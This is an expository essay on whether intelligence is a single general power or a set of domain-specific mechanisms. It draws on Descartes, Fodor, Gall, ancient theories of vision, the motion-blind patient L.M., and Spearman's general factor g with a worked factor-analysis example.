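# Is Intelligence General or Domain-Specific? The Spotlight Picture of Cognition

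## The spotlight picture of intelligence and its rival

The spotlight picture of intelligence is the view that a mind has a single power of thought that works the same way on every subject, like a spotlight that can be pointed at any object. On the rival view, thinking depends on mechanisms and bodies of knowledge that each serve a particular kind of problem, and "intelligence" is a loose collective name for what they achieve together. Philosophers have argued over the two views for centuries, and psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have since joined the debate. The answer matters in practice because, for example, a school that expects Latin to sharpen its pupils' minds for every other subject is assuming that the spotlight picture is right.

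### Descartes's sunlight

The classic statement of the spotlight picture comes from the French philosopher René Descartes, in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, a treatise he probably abandoned around 1628. Under the first rule, he writes that all the sciences are nothing but human intelligence ("human wisdom" in other translations), which "always remains one and the same". He says its subjects change it no more than objects change the sunlight that falls on them. The image is related to an older theory that eyes see by sending out rays, but Descartes uses it to illustrate constancy.

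Descartes reaches the image by arguing against specialisation in the sciences. People notice that someone who practises a single craft becomes better at it than someone who practises several, since hands used to farm work do not easily learn the lyre, and they conclude that the sciences should also be studied one at a time. Descartes rejects the analogy because crafts depend on the body and its habits, whereas the sciences consist entirely in the mind's knowing things, and knowing one truth helps a person discover the next. He even claims that the sciences are so closely connected that learning them all together is much easier than separating one from the rest, a bold prediction that, unlike the metaphor, could be tested.

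In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes added a second image. He described reason as a universal instrument that serves in every kind of situation, whereas the organs of an animal or a machine need a particular arrangement for each particular action. He therefore used breadth as a test of reason. A machine might do some things as well as people do or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would reveal that it acted from the layout of its parts and not from understanding. He applied the same test to animals. He took narrow excellence as a sign of mere mechanism, as in a clock, which nobody credits with a mind even though it keeps time more accurately than any person.

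Descartes did not accept everything that the sunlight image might suggest. In his fourth rule, he writes that the human mind contains the first seeds of useful thoughts, which is a kind of inborn knowledge. At the start of the *Discourse*, he leans toward the common opinion that reason is complete in every person, so that people differ in how they use it, not in how much they have. A modern psychologist who thinks that general intelligence varies from person to person therefore disagrees with Descartes on an important point, even if they share a metaphor.

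### Four claims in one image

The metaphor is easier to test in pieces. It contains four claims: uniformity, content-independence, redirection and single strength.

Uniformity is the claim that the same mental process operates whatever the subject. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, illustrates it with the old idea of a faculty of judgement, which recognises sameness and difference among ideas. If uniformity holds, the same faculty distinguishes weight from mass in physics and torts from misdemeanours in law. Researchers could support uniformity by finding one mechanism at work both when people identify wildflowers and when they balance a chequebook (also Fodor's example). An injury that removed a person's ability in one subject and spared the others would be evidence against it. Prosopagnosia, an impaired ability to recognise faces, is a similar case, since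 it occurs in people whose cognition is otherwise normal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). A defender of uniformity can fairly reply that recognising a face is perception and that the claim concerns thought, but this reply narrows the claim.

Content-independence is the claim that the process needs no knowledge of the subject, whether inborn or acquired. In its favour, Descartes says that people who have never studied often judge what they encounter more soundly than people who have spent all their time in the schools. This is the right sort of evidence, but it is weak because he had a quarrel with the schools. The standard counter-example is chess. Top players remember the arrangement of pieces on a board better than they remember other things, but the advantage disappears when the pieces are arranged in ways that make no sense, a result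 Fodor takes from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. The advantage therefore depends on the player's knowledge of chess rather than on a remarkable memory in general. Fodor's explanation is that people remember what they understand, and a strong player recalls where the pieces stand because he grasps how they might have got there.

Redirection is the claim that a mind can take ability gained or used on one subject and apply it to another with little loss. If intellectual skills instead behave as Descartes thought the manual skills of his farmer and lyre-player do, years of geometry would make someone better only at geometry. Redirection would be supported if students of geometry learned law faster than equally able students who had spent those hours on something unrelated to either subject. The two groups need to be equally able because people who choose geometry may have been quick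 learners to begin with.

Single strength is the claim that one quantity largely determines how well a mind does on every subject, as a lamp's brightness determines how well it lights whatever is in front of it. Scores on different mental tests correlate positively, which supports the claim, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called *g*. Evidence that many people are much better at some subjects than at others would count against it. In Fodor's invented example, Jones is good at mathematics and awful at metaphysics, and Smith is the opposite. Most people have met someone like Jones, but we would have to measure how common such people are and how uneven their abilities are.

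### Horizontal and vertical faculties

The rival picture grew out of the old practice of dividing the mind into powers, or faculties. Aristotle began with nutrition, perception and mind, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a typical list from the Middle Ages onwards might include perception, memory, will, judgement, intellect and imagination. Fodor calls such faculties horizontal, because each one works across all subjects. Memory is clearly horizontal in Plato's *Theaetetus*, which compares it to an aviary. A person catches pieces of knowledge, shuts them all in the same cage, and later reaches in to take one out. Where a memory sits in the cage may depend on how old it is or how often its owner has rehearsed it, but never on what it is about. Separate memories for faces and for tunes would therefore not be horizontal faculties.

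A mind with several horizontal faculties still has a division of labour, since imagining and judging are different jobs, but each faculty works on every subject. So finding that the mind has parts does little to undermine the spotlight picture, which depends on whether those parts are divided by type of operation or by subject.

Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), the physician who founded phrenology, held that mental powers divide by subject. He thought the aptitudes for music and mathematics each had their own memory and judgement, and he denied that memory, attention or judgement existed as general powers. He argued that a musician must perceive the relations of tones, remember music, and judge melody and harmony, and that all these abilities are as strong or weak as the musical power. Fodor called such powers vertical faculties, a term Gall never used. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird,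 in the London Review of Books' *whirring away*, gives tap-dancing and mental arithmetic as examples of vertical faculties, each covering a whole skill. On the horizontal view, he explains, remembering a number and remembering a dance-step are the same process with different contents.

Fodor explains Gall's view of intellect by comparing it to acuity. Sight and hearing can both be acute, but nobody thinks a single faculty of acuity serves both. Acuity is a measure of how well each sense works. For Gall, intellect is likewise a measure of how well a fundamental power works, so a person may have plenty of it in one power and very little in the others. He also liked to argue from animals. A bird builds nests and sings, but it would be a mistake to credit it with a general intelligence that it applies to both.

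Gall's reputation has suffered from phrenology, the practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. It rested on his mistaken beliefs that the size of a brain area measured the strength of its faculty and that the skull fitted the brain closely enough to show that size. The idea of vertical faculties doesn't depend on either belief. Gall also deserves some credit for his method. Hufendiek and Wild (2015), in *Faculties and Modularity*, note that he treated the relation between mental functions and brain areas as an empirical question and rejected the traditional faculties as speculative.

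### Domains, mechanisms and modules

The modern debate has replaced Gall's vocabulary with three terms. A domain is a class of problems that share content or structure, such as faces, grammar or chess. Domains are usually narrower than the senses. Colour, visual shape and voice recognition are standard candidates, and each is only part of seeing or hearing. A domain-specific mechanism is a process that works only on one domain, or much better on one than on others. Specificity comes in degrees, and a domain-specific mechanism need not be innate, since years of practice might build one.

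If a domain is whatever a given mechanism handles, these definitions make every mechanism domain-specific and settle the debate in advance. Fodor sees this and explicitly assumes that one can identify domains without first knowing what the mechanisms are. That is easy for wildflowers and chequebooks, but harder for cases such as "reasoning about cheats" and "reasoning about rules", where the way a researcher draws the boundary can decide the result.

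A module is a specialised mental mechanism, but writers also use the word in several stricter senses and often misunderstand one another as a result. In Fodor's sense, a module is also fast, automatic and closed to most of the other information in the mind. The linguist Noam Chomsky's modules, on one common reading, are inborn bodies of information, such as constraints on what a human language can be like, rather than processes. Evolutionary psychologists count as a module any mental system with a specific function for which natural selection favoured it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they do not require it to be fast, closed off or even domain-specific.

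Either a body of information or a process can be specific to a subject. The chess player may have special machinery for chess, or he may have ordinary machinery and a large stock of chess knowledge. Only special machinery would be a vertical faculty in Gall's sense.

A mind can also be partly horizontal and partly vertical. Fodor defended a mixed design in which perception and language run on modules, while reasoning and forming beliefs do not. He remarks that probably nobody believes in faculties so horizontal that every thought might at some time pass through them. Such faculties are a point of reference, and the pure form of the spotlight picture is best read the same way.

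### How the claims come apart

Gall's main argument against horizontal faculties was that if one faculty of memory served every subject, a person with a good memory should learn geometry, music, mechanics and arithmetic with equal ease. People plainly do not, so he concluded that no single faculty of memory exists.

Fodor rightly thinks the argument fails. A faculty can be the same in every domain and still be strong in one use and weak in another, provided that the uses differ. Each skill may draw on its own mixture of horizontal faculties. Music might need much perceptual sharpness and some sensibility, while geometry needs them in other proportions. A person whose mixture suits music will look gifted there and ordinary elsewhere. The objects may also make a difference. Descartes held that arithmetic and geometry are the easiest sciences because their objects are so pure and simple, and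 that the same mind that hardly ever errs there falls into guesswork in most other fields.

Specialised mechanisms can also produce correlated test scores. In a workshop where single-purpose machines share one electricity supply, they all slow down when the voltage sags, so the lathe and the drill tend to have good days together. An inspector who saw only the output figures might wrongly infer that there was one master machine. General health or the quality of nerve tissue could have the same effect as the voltage in a brain that consisted entirely of specialised mechanisms. Positive correlations among mental tests, however strong, therefore do not establish that intelligence is uniform.

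Uniformity can survive the failure of content-independence too. Fodor imagines that people are born knowing the axioms of arithmetic. Even then, they might draw conclusions from those axioms by the same process they use on legal questions or an income tax return, in which case their reasoning would be general even though the knowledge was specific to number. The chess result fits this pattern, because an ordinary memory with chess knowledge to work on would produce everything that de Groot observed.

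Redirection is the claim that people most often confuse with uniformity, but the associationist school of psychology kept the two apart. The associationists, from David Hume to the behaviourists, tried to explain all of mental life by a single capacity to form associations between ideas or between stimuli and responses. Yet the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who belonged to this tradition, agreed with Gall that there is no such thing as memory in general. He held that there are only particular connections between particular mental events, some stronger than others. On this view, practice strengthens the connections that a person practises, and there is no reason to expect the others to gain, even though the same process forms them all.

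Redirection can also succeed for reasons that don't support the spotlight picture. A student who knows algebra has an advantage on the first day of physics because physics uses algebra. Her advantage comes from what she already knows, and that knowledge helps only in subjects that use it.

### Five meanings of "general"

Much of the disagreement over whether intelligence is general comes from the word itself, which people use in at least five ways.

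In the most demanding sense, a general intelligence could solve every problem that any computer could solve in principle. In a far more modest sense, it can learn many different things, which is possible whether the four claims are true or false. Three other meanings are close to particular claims. Psychologists who work with tests often mean that a person scores at about the same level on all of them (single strength). Theorists of mental structure mean that one mechanism handles all tasks (uniformity), and teachers tend to mean that skill carries over from subject to subject (redirection).

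Four cases show how far apart these meanings lie.

| | Solves every computable problem | Learns many things | Scores evenly | Uses one mechanism | Carries skill across subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | Learns nothing | No: near-perfect at arithmetic, no score elsewhere | Possibly, within arithmetic | No |
| Bat's sonar | No | No, though the bat learns other things by other means | No | Specialised for echoes | No, though it serves both hunting and steering |
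| Chess grandmaster | No | Yes | No: chess memory far above other memory | Open question | Little, for the memory advantage |
| Well-read adult | No | Yes | More nearly than the others | Open question | In part |

"One mechanism" is a poor definition of generality by itself, because a device such as a calculator can use a single mechanism for everything it does and still do very little. A programmable computer with enough memory and time could run any program, and so could a patient adult with a pencil and unlimited paper. But in both cases somebody has to supply the program, and being able to follow any program is much less than being able to find one for every problem. The "no" in the table's first column refers to the ability to find programs.

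The bat's sonar, which locates objects from the echoes of the animal's own calls, is close to what Descartes had in mind when he wrote about animals and clocks, a mechanism that is brilliant within its domain and useless outside it. But a mechanism that takes in only a narrow kind of information can still serve many purposes. The bat uses sonar both to chase insects and to avoid branches, which are different tasks for the bat even though the sonar does the same thing in each, locating objects.

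Evenness is the hardest of the five to define. No natural scale compares a memory for tunes with skill at algebra, so testers compare each score with other people's scores. The well-read adult is even in the sense that she ranks at about the same level relative to other people on most tests. The calculator cannot be ranked among those people, and ordinary tests do not measure the grandmaster's most striking ability.

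The grandmaster also shows how narrow a skill can be. His advantage in remembering positions does not extend even to a scrambled board with the same pieces, let alone to another subject. Other things he has learned, such as patience or the habit of checking a plan, might still be useful elsewhere, and the memory result has no bearing on those. The well-read adult can use her reading skill almost everywhere, but most of her knowledge, such as what she knows about the French Revolution, will not help her with an unrelated task like long division.

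The mechanism remains an open question for both of them, and watching them perform will not settle it. Fodor makes the point with two adding machines. One adds in a single basic operation, perhaps by measuring voltages, and the other adds in a series of smaller steps. Given the same numbers, they return the same sums, so nobody can tell them apart from their inputs and outputs alone. To decide whether a human being uses one mechanism or many, a researcher needs other evidence, such as brain injuries or characteristic patterns of error.

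Descartes's argument in the *Discourse* looks weakest where it infers a single universal instrument from the breadth of human ability. Many specialized parts could produce the same breadth, just as a department store sells almost everything by having many departments. Descartes held that no machine could practically have enough separate organs to cope with all the situations of life, but whether a brain could is an empirical question he had no means of answering.

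### Two other spotlights

Psychologists who study vision also use a spotlight metaphor, which is easily confused with this one. Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, reported that people detect a visual signal sooner when a cue has indicated where it will appear. They attributed the gain to the alignment of a central attentional system with the pathways that the signal will activate. They also considered whether people just demand less evidence before responding at an expected location, but judged that this explanation ignored important facts about how expectation improves performance. Luck (1994) uses the idea of an attentional spotlight to describe the proposal that Michael Posner made in 1980. A cue lets the viewer align the spotlight with the right place in advance, whereas the viewer can align it with an uncued place only after the signal arrives.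 Eimer (2000) notes that the effect does not depend on moving the eyes or head, which is why researchers have assumed a beam that people can move at will through visual space.

This spotlight selects a place but doesn't determine what happens to the information afterwards, which could go to one general process or to separate mechanisms for faces, printed words and moving objects. Gall would have objected to a system of attention shared by all the faculties, since he thought that each had its own. Most of his successors need not object, because a mind may have both a single movable attention and many specialized mechanisms that process what it selects.

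The philosopher Karl Popper used a searchlight to describe how knowledge grows. He was arguing against what he called the bucket theory, on which the mind begins empty and the senses fill it. A searchlight lights up only what somebody points it at, and in Popper's account an observer's expectations and theories determine where it points, so the observer needs some idea of what to look for before observing anything. According to *Searching for the Searchlight Theory*, he offered this as a model for individual learning in people and animals, the evolution of life and the growth of science. The model resembles uniformity in its generality, but it conflicts with the spotlight picture on content-independence, because where the searchlight points depends on what the observer already believes about the subject.

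## The comparison with early theories of vision

About two thousand years before Descartes compared intelligence to sunlight, Greek writers explained eyesight as a kind of beam. On this theory, which historians call extramission, a person sees because something leaves the eye and reaches the object. The rival theory, intromission, correctly held that something from the object enters the eye. This history matters to the debate about intelligence because seeing, like thinking, can seem to be a single power that a person aims at one thing after another.

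### Rays from the eye

In *The fire that comes from the eye*, Gross (1999) counts Alcmaeon of Croton among the earliest known neuroscientists. Writing around 450 BCE, Alcmaeon noted that a person struck in the eye sees a flash. He concluded that the eye contains fire and attributed vision to its gleam. Plato, in the *Timaeus*, described a gentle fire, akin to daylight, that the gods caused to flow out through the eyes. In the passage Gross quotes, sight results only when the motions of whatever this fire touches travel back through the body to the soul.

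The mathematician Euclid, writing around 300 BCE, was interested in the geometry of vision. In his *Optics*, straight rays spread out from the eye, and people see only the things the rays fall on. Goodwin (2016) quotes this rule in *Debate*. In Euclid's theory, a distant tree looks small because it fills only a narrow angle between the rays.

Euclid also argued against the main rival theory. Democritus had taught in the fifth century BCE that every object constantly gives off copies of itself, called *eidola*, and that people see the object when a copy enters the eye. Euclid's reply appears in Sekuler (2004), *Theories of light; theories of vision*. If images of everything were always arriving, a person hunting for a needle would see it at once, but people can search for some time and miss it. Euclid expected someone to blame poor concentration, and he answered that people who are busy talking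 often find the thing sooner than the careful searcher does. His own theory explains why the needle is missed, because rays that spread out have gaps between them, and a needle can lie in a gap until the eye moves.

The observation is correct, and it refutes the idea that an image is seen whenever it reaches the eye. But it doesn't show that anything leaves the eye. Light from the needle may be reaching the eye all along while the processes behind the eye fail to pick it out, which is roughly the modern explanation. Only a small central part of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, resolves fine detail, and attention selects from what comes in.

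It is also hard to explain how the copies would keep their formation in flight, as in Sekuler's example of marchers in a parade. Mirrors are also a problem, because a copy flying away from a man should have its back to him, yet he sees his own face.

Extramission also had critics. Aristotle thought it "unreasonable to suppose that seeing occurs by something issuing from the eye" (quoted in Stanford University's *A History of the Eye*). In *On Sense and the Sensible*, he asked why people cannot see in the dark if the eye shines like a lantern. Plato's answer was that the inner fire needs daylight to join with, which saves the theory but gives the fire a smaller role in sight.

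### Alhazen and Kepler

Ibn al-Haytham, known in Europe as Alhazen, worked out most of the modern account around the year 1000, using experiments rather than relying on authorities as others did. He studied the afterimages people see after looking at something bright, which are easy to explain if light acts on the eye but hard to explain if sight flows outward from it. According to Sekuler, he also showed that whether an object is visible can depend on the light. His best example was the stars, which earlier writers believed went out during the day.

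If we see by light entering the eye, the result ought to be a blur, because every point of an object sends light in all directions, and so light from every point in the scene reaches every part of the eye's surface. Alhazen needed one point in the eye for each point in the scene. According to Muslim Heritage, he proposed that only the rays that meet the crystalline humour (the lens) at a right angle pass straight through. The rest bend, and he supposed that bent rays are too weak to perceive. He also compared the eye to a camera obscura, a dark chamber in which light from a small hole projects an image on the opposite wall.

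The astronomer Johannes Kepler found a better answer soon after 1600. The eye uses the slanting rays as well, because its lens bends all the rays from one point of the scene until they meet at one point on the retina. Together these points form a picture. *Exploring Extramission* (Schott, 2019) credits Kepler with finally disproving the old theory. However, the picture is upside down, and Kepler left it to others to explain what happens beyond the retina, which is most of the process of seeing.

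Cottrell and Winer (1994) note in *Development in the Understanding of Perception* that Descartes helped to establish this new account of the eye. Although he compared intelligence to sunlight, he did not believe that eyes emit light.

### Who still believes in eye rays

Some people who have never heard of Euclid still believe the old theory. In a written questionnaire, Cottrell and Winer asked American pupils and students whether "rays or energy or something else" goes out of people's eyes when they look at something. Thirty of 52 sixth-graders, aged about eleven, said yes, but only 5 of 49 college students did.

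In a second study, the researchers read the questions aloud to one person at a time. They began with warm-up questions, including absurd ones about seeing with the ears, to discourage people from agreeing with everything. They asked separately about things going out and things coming in, and also asked people to choose between "in", "out" and "both". People also saw three drawings of a person, with arrows pointing into the eyes, out of the eyes, or both ways.

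| | Said something goes out | Said something comes in | Chose "in" over "out" and "both" | Chose a drawing with outgoing arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grade (about 7) | 49% | 54% | 15% | 85% |
| Third grade (about 9) | 70% | 60% | 15% | 95% |
| Fifth grade (about 11) | 51% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| College | 33% | 88% | 61% | 41% |

The first-graders were probably guessing at the two yes-or-no questions, since they split almost evenly on both. Guessing doesn't explain the results for the drawings, because only a handful of children at any age chose the correct one. Most of the college students who answered incorrectly chose "both", so they knew that light enters the eye but thought that something leaves it as well.

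How many adults express the belief depends heavily on how researchers ask. A tenth of the students agreed on paper and a third agreed aloud, though the first group was taking an advanced psychology course and the second an introductory one. The spoken question also listed "mind waves" among the things that might leave the eyes, which could have suggested the idea. But Cottrell and Winer cite another study that didn't mention mind waves and still found the belief in 24% of 68 college students. In *Perceiving the Power of the Peeper*, the Los Angeles Times reported that the figure was at least half in another of Winer's studies. People also say this about sight more than about the other senses. Only 14% of the college students thought that something leaves the ears when people hear, and 10% that something leaves the nose when they smell.

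Pointing out the contradiction doesn't help much. The researchers confronted people whose answers conflicted, for instance by asking how looks could meet if nothing goes out of the eyes, and then repeated the three-way question. The share of college students who chose "in" fell from 61% to 45%. Winer, Cottrell and colleagues (1996), in *Conditions Affecting Beliefs about Visual Perception among Children and Adults*, asked about objects that give off light. Under some conditions more people then said that something enters the eye, but hardly anyone gave up the belief in outgoing rays.

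Ordinary college teaching had little effect on the misconception in the experiments reported in *The persistence of a misconception about vision after educational interventions* (2001). A simplified lesson on what enters the eye helped somewhat, as did a lesson that directly challenged the misconception, but older participants improved only on tests given soon afterwards. In *Fundamentally Misunderstanding Visual Perception*, Winer, Cottrell and colleagues (2002) describe the "abject failure" of traditional teaching to remove the belief. People evidently learn the correct account without giving up the old one.

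### What happens behind the retina

The retinal image Kepler described is only the starting point for vision. The brain processes colour, motion and form largely separately, and some of the clearest evidence comes from people who have lost the ability to perceive one but can still perceive the others.

In 1983, the neuropsychologist Josef Zihl and his colleagues described a woman, L.M., who had lost almost all perception of motion after damage to both sides of the back of her brain. When she poured tea, the stream looked frozen, and she could not tell when to stop because she could not see the level rise in the cup. Crossing a road frightened her because a car that seemed far away would suddenly be very near. Yet she could see colours and recognise objects, and she could still follow movement by sound and touch.

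Other patients lose colour vision after brain damage but still see movement. Without them, we could more easily explain the loss of motion vision by supposing that motion is just the hardest thing to see and so the first to go when the whole system is weakened. We would expect losses in both directions if partly separate processes handle colour and motion. Nothing in ordinary experience suggests this separation, because a red bus driving past looks like one thing, not a separate colour, shape and movement.

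AI researchers learned how much work seeing involves by trying to program it. In July 1966, Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a memo, *The Summer Vision Project*, assigning the laboratory's summer workers to build "a significant part" of a visual system. They were to start with balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background, then move on in August to objects like tools and cups. The final aim was a program that could name the objects in front of a camera. The plan was more modest than the common retelling, in which Papert meant to solve vision in one summer, but it was still far too hopeful, and the problem occupied researchers for decades.

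Difficulty is weaker evidence than L.M.'s case, though. It shows that a visual system has a great deal to do, but not that separate mechanisms do it. Machine vision eventually improved enormously, largely through training general learning methods on huge collections of pictures, with no separate program for each kind of object.

### Instinct blindness

The optimism of 1966 is easy to understand, because seeing a cup takes no effort. In *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness* (1994), Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argue that when a mental mechanism works fast and well, people notice only the result and mistake it for a plain fact about the world. Someone who glances round a kitchen sees cups, a table and an annoyed friend, with no sense that her mind had to work out where the cup ends and the table begins, or what the friend's face means. Psychologists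 are in the same position, so they do not look for these mechanisms and mostly study what people find hard, such as formal logic.

Cosmides and Tooby extend the claim from seeing to reasoning. They write that the mechanisms behind everyday inferences are "no more accessible to consciousness than retinal cells and line detectors". Their example is the thought that we should help a man because he is the victim of an unlucky tragedy, which seems to need no explanation. The claim that he does not deserve help *because* he is the victim of an unlucky tragedy sounds bizarre, although it contains no logical contradiction. They conclude that people follow rules of social reasoning much as they follow the grammar of their own language, without noticing that there are rules. They also quote the psychologist William James, who suspected that a broody hen would find it monstrous that any creature could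 be indifferent to a nestful of eggs.

The argument answers the objection that a person would know if she had special machinery for judging who deserves help. She would not, just as L.M. did not know before her illness that she had special machinery for seeing motion. But being unaware of a mechanism is not evidence that it exists. The sentence about the unlucky man could sound strange because of an inborn rule, or because the listener has a general ability to reason and has spent a lifetime learning what people count as fair. Practice can also make a skill effortless, as when a fluent reader, who once had to learn to read, takes in a street sign without trying. Instinct blindness is therefore a good reason to distrust introspection about how the mind works, but the case for any particular mechanism has to come from experiments.

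### The analogy and its limits

Early theories of vision treated seeing as a single power that goes out from the viewer to the object, but it turned out to be many processes that act on incoming information. Thinking also feels like a single power that a person points at a subject. By analogy, it may well be many processes too.

Seeing may never have felt like one outgoing power. Democritus, for example, thought that sight came from something entering the eye. Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt (2025), in *Scientific or Naïve*, point out that untrained people hold both ideas, sometimes at the same time. In their earlier surveys, laypeople split almost evenly on whether we see objects directly or by way of mental images, and many felt drawn to both answers. If common sense is this divided about vision, science had no single impression to overturn.

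The belief in rays may also come from watching other people, and have little to do with how one's own seeing feels. The British Psychological Society's *Our brains “see” beams of motion emanating from people’s faces* (2021) describes an experiment by the Princeton psychologists Arvid Guterstam and Michael Graziano. They showed more than 650 people a pair of mirror-image faces looking toward the same object and asked which face was paying more attention to it. Some dots in the background drifted from one face toward the object, so faintly that only seven participants noticed. People became 6% more likely to choose that face. The effect disappeared when the dots drifted the other way. In *A motion aftereffect from viewing other people's gaze*, people who had looked at a face gazing at an object tended to judge that test patterns were moving in the opposite direction to the gaze, as happens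 after watching real movement. The brain apparently treats another person's gaze as something that travels. It is much harder to establish whether this is why the Greeks believed in eye rays.

Graziano has a broader theory that fits the analogy better. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* explains that, in this theory, the brain keeps a simplified sketch of its own attention. Because the sketch leaves out how attention works, awareness seems like a fluid flowing out of the eyes. If that is correct, people are wrong about their own attention for a reason that could easily apply to their thinking too.

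The step from one power to many processes also conflates two discoveries. Kepler showed that light travels into the eye, not out of it. He did not show that vision has parts, and his account would work just as well if a single process handled the whole picture on the retina. The evidence for parts came centuries later, from patients like L.M. and from studies of the brain. Only this later discovery bears on the claim of uniformity, so the fact that eye rays are a myth is no reason to reject general intelligence.

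Thinking does not always feel like one power, either. Many people say they are bad with numbers but good at understanding people, which is closer to Gall's view than to Descartes's. Long division feels like a series of laborious steps, so it is unlikely to be an example of instinct blindness.

Even where thinking does feel simple, the feeling doesn't show whether it is complex, since some things feel simple because they are. If introspection can't detect mental mechanisms, it can't distinguish a mind with a hundred of them from a mind with one. The history of vision therefore removes a reason for believing in a single power, that thinking feels like one, but gives no evidence for many powers.

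Even if thinking has parts, as vision does, it is unclear what kind of parts to expect. Fodor counts colour as a domain, and in that sense the process L.M. lost was domain-specific. But she lost the ability to see movement in both tea and cars, so the process served every subject that involves movement. If thought were divided in the same way, its parts would be horizontal faculties, which a defender of the spotlight picture can accept. Brain regions that respond mainly to faces would be a closer model for what Gall had in mind.

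Euclid's geometry is another reason not to read too much into the analogy. His physics was wrong, but his diagrams worked because a straight line between the eye and a tree is the same line whichever way light travels along it. He could correctly calculate how large the tree would look from twice the distance. Similarly, a single measure of intelligence might predict how people do at school or at work even if nothing in the brain corresponds to a single power.

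The image of the beam is also partly right. People direct their eyes and, as in Posner's cueing experiments, their attention. Schott suggests that extramission survives today as an idea about gaze and perception rather than optics. People can direct their thoughts in the same sense, as when a person stops worrying about her tax return and thinks about chess. But how well she then plays depends on the processes and knowledge she has for chess. Similarly, L.M. could not have seen the cars move just by turning her head toward the road.

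## Why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others

A pupil who comes near the top of the class in French usually does better than average in mathematics too. Similarly, adults who do well on a vocabulary test tend to do well on tests of arithmetic and of picturing rotated shapes. This pattern is the main evidence for single strength, the claim that one quantity largely determines how well a mind does on every subject. Hundreds of studies have found the pattern, but psychologists still disagree about what causes it.

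### Spearman's schoolboys

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman set out to measure this pattern. He tested how finely the 24 oldest children at a Berkshire village school could tell apart tones, shades of grey and weights. He also used examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics from a preparatory school that mostly trained boys for Harrow. He adjusted the boys' class positions for age, tested their sense of pitch with a one-stringed instrument, and obtained a ranking of musical ability for the 22 who took music lessons.

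A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The correlations among the four subjects, musical ability and pitch discrimination (telling two notes apart) were all positive. Classics correlated at 0.83 with French, 0.70 with mathematics and 0.63 with music. The lowest correlation, between musical ability and pitch discrimination, was 0.40. Oddly, musical ability correlated more strongly with mathematics, at 0.51.

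Spearman also found that when the six abilities are listed in a table from classics to music, the correlations almost always shrink along each row and down each column. We would expect this if each ability depended on the same thing to a different degree. He concluded that dissimilar subjects correlate only because they all depend on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". By adding the words in brackets, he left open most of the questions that people later argued about. He estimated that this function accounted for 99% of the differences between children in classics, 74% in mathematics and 49% in music, but only 19% in judging weights.

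These figures look more precise than they are. Spearman tested few children, and he scaled up his raw correlations to allow for measurement errors that he could only partly check. Elsewhere in the paper, the same kind of correction gave correlations of 1.01 and 1.04, above the maximum possible value of 1, which he attributed to chance. He also found an exception to his own rule, since Latin grammar and Latin translation had more in common than the general function could explain, as did two kinds of French exercise. About a quarter of what each pair shared was specific to that pair.

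### One factor behind four tests

Spearman's reasoning grew into factor analysis, a family of methods that summarise many correlated measurements with a few factors. The simplest version assumes that every test score combines a part that reflects a factor common to all the tests with a part specific to that test, which includes luck on the day. A test's loading is its correlation with the common factor. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with one another, two tests correlate only through the common factor, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

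Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7, mental rotation 0.6 and recalling digits 0.5. The correlation between any two of these tests should then be the product of their loadings, so vocabulary and arithmetic should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56.

| | Arithmetic | Mental rotation | Recalling digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
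| Mental rotation | | | 0.30 |

Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance (the spread of scores between people) associated with the factor. The shares here are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, an average of 43.5%.

A researcher works in the opposite direction, starting with the correlations and looking for loadings that would produce them. To find the loading of vocabulary, she can multiply its correlations with arithmetic and rotation, divide by the correlation between those two, and take the square root. The division gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. Using arithmetic and digits, or rotation and digits, would also give 0.64. This agreement is the real test of a one-factor theory, because correlations need not agree in this way. In Spearman's raw table, the three possible pairs of school subjects other than classics give 0.97, 0.87 and 0.85 for the squared loading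 of classics, which are close but not equal. The one-factor theory clearly failed when later psychologists collected larger and more varied sets of scores.

### How much *g* accounts for

Psychologists kept the general factor, *g*, but added narrower factors beneath it because some abilities are especially closely related. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to replace *g* with a set of separate "primary mental abilities", but these also correlated with one another, which implied a general factor above them. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which draws on what they have learned. According to *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual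 differences and trait EI*, the most widely accepted model today descends from Cattell's and has three levels, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones in the middle and *g* at the top.

According to Kovacs and Conway's *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), *g* usually accounts for about 40% or 50% of the variance in large and varied sets of tests. The essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), by a statistics teacher, gives a range from a quarter to two-thirds, with a third being more typical.

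Even the higher figures allow for people who do much better on some tests than on others. If a test has a loading of 0.7, *g* accounts for about half the variance in its scores. Assuming scores follow the usual bell curve, about one in six people at the 84th percentile of *g* will still score below average on that test. Fodor's Jones, who is good at mathematics and awful at metaphysics, would be unusual but not extremely rare. So single strength holds only in a weak form. A person's *g* helps predict how they will do on almost any mental test, but it seldom determines the result.

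Changes in scores over time also make it hard to believe that one quantity determines them all. Kovacs and Conway note that in some countries scores on tests of abstract reasoning, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation. Scores in vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only two or three points in half a century. Some defenders of *g* reply that particular abilities improved while *g* stayed the same, but other researchers dispute this. Either way, a population became much better at one kind of thinking without improving much at others.

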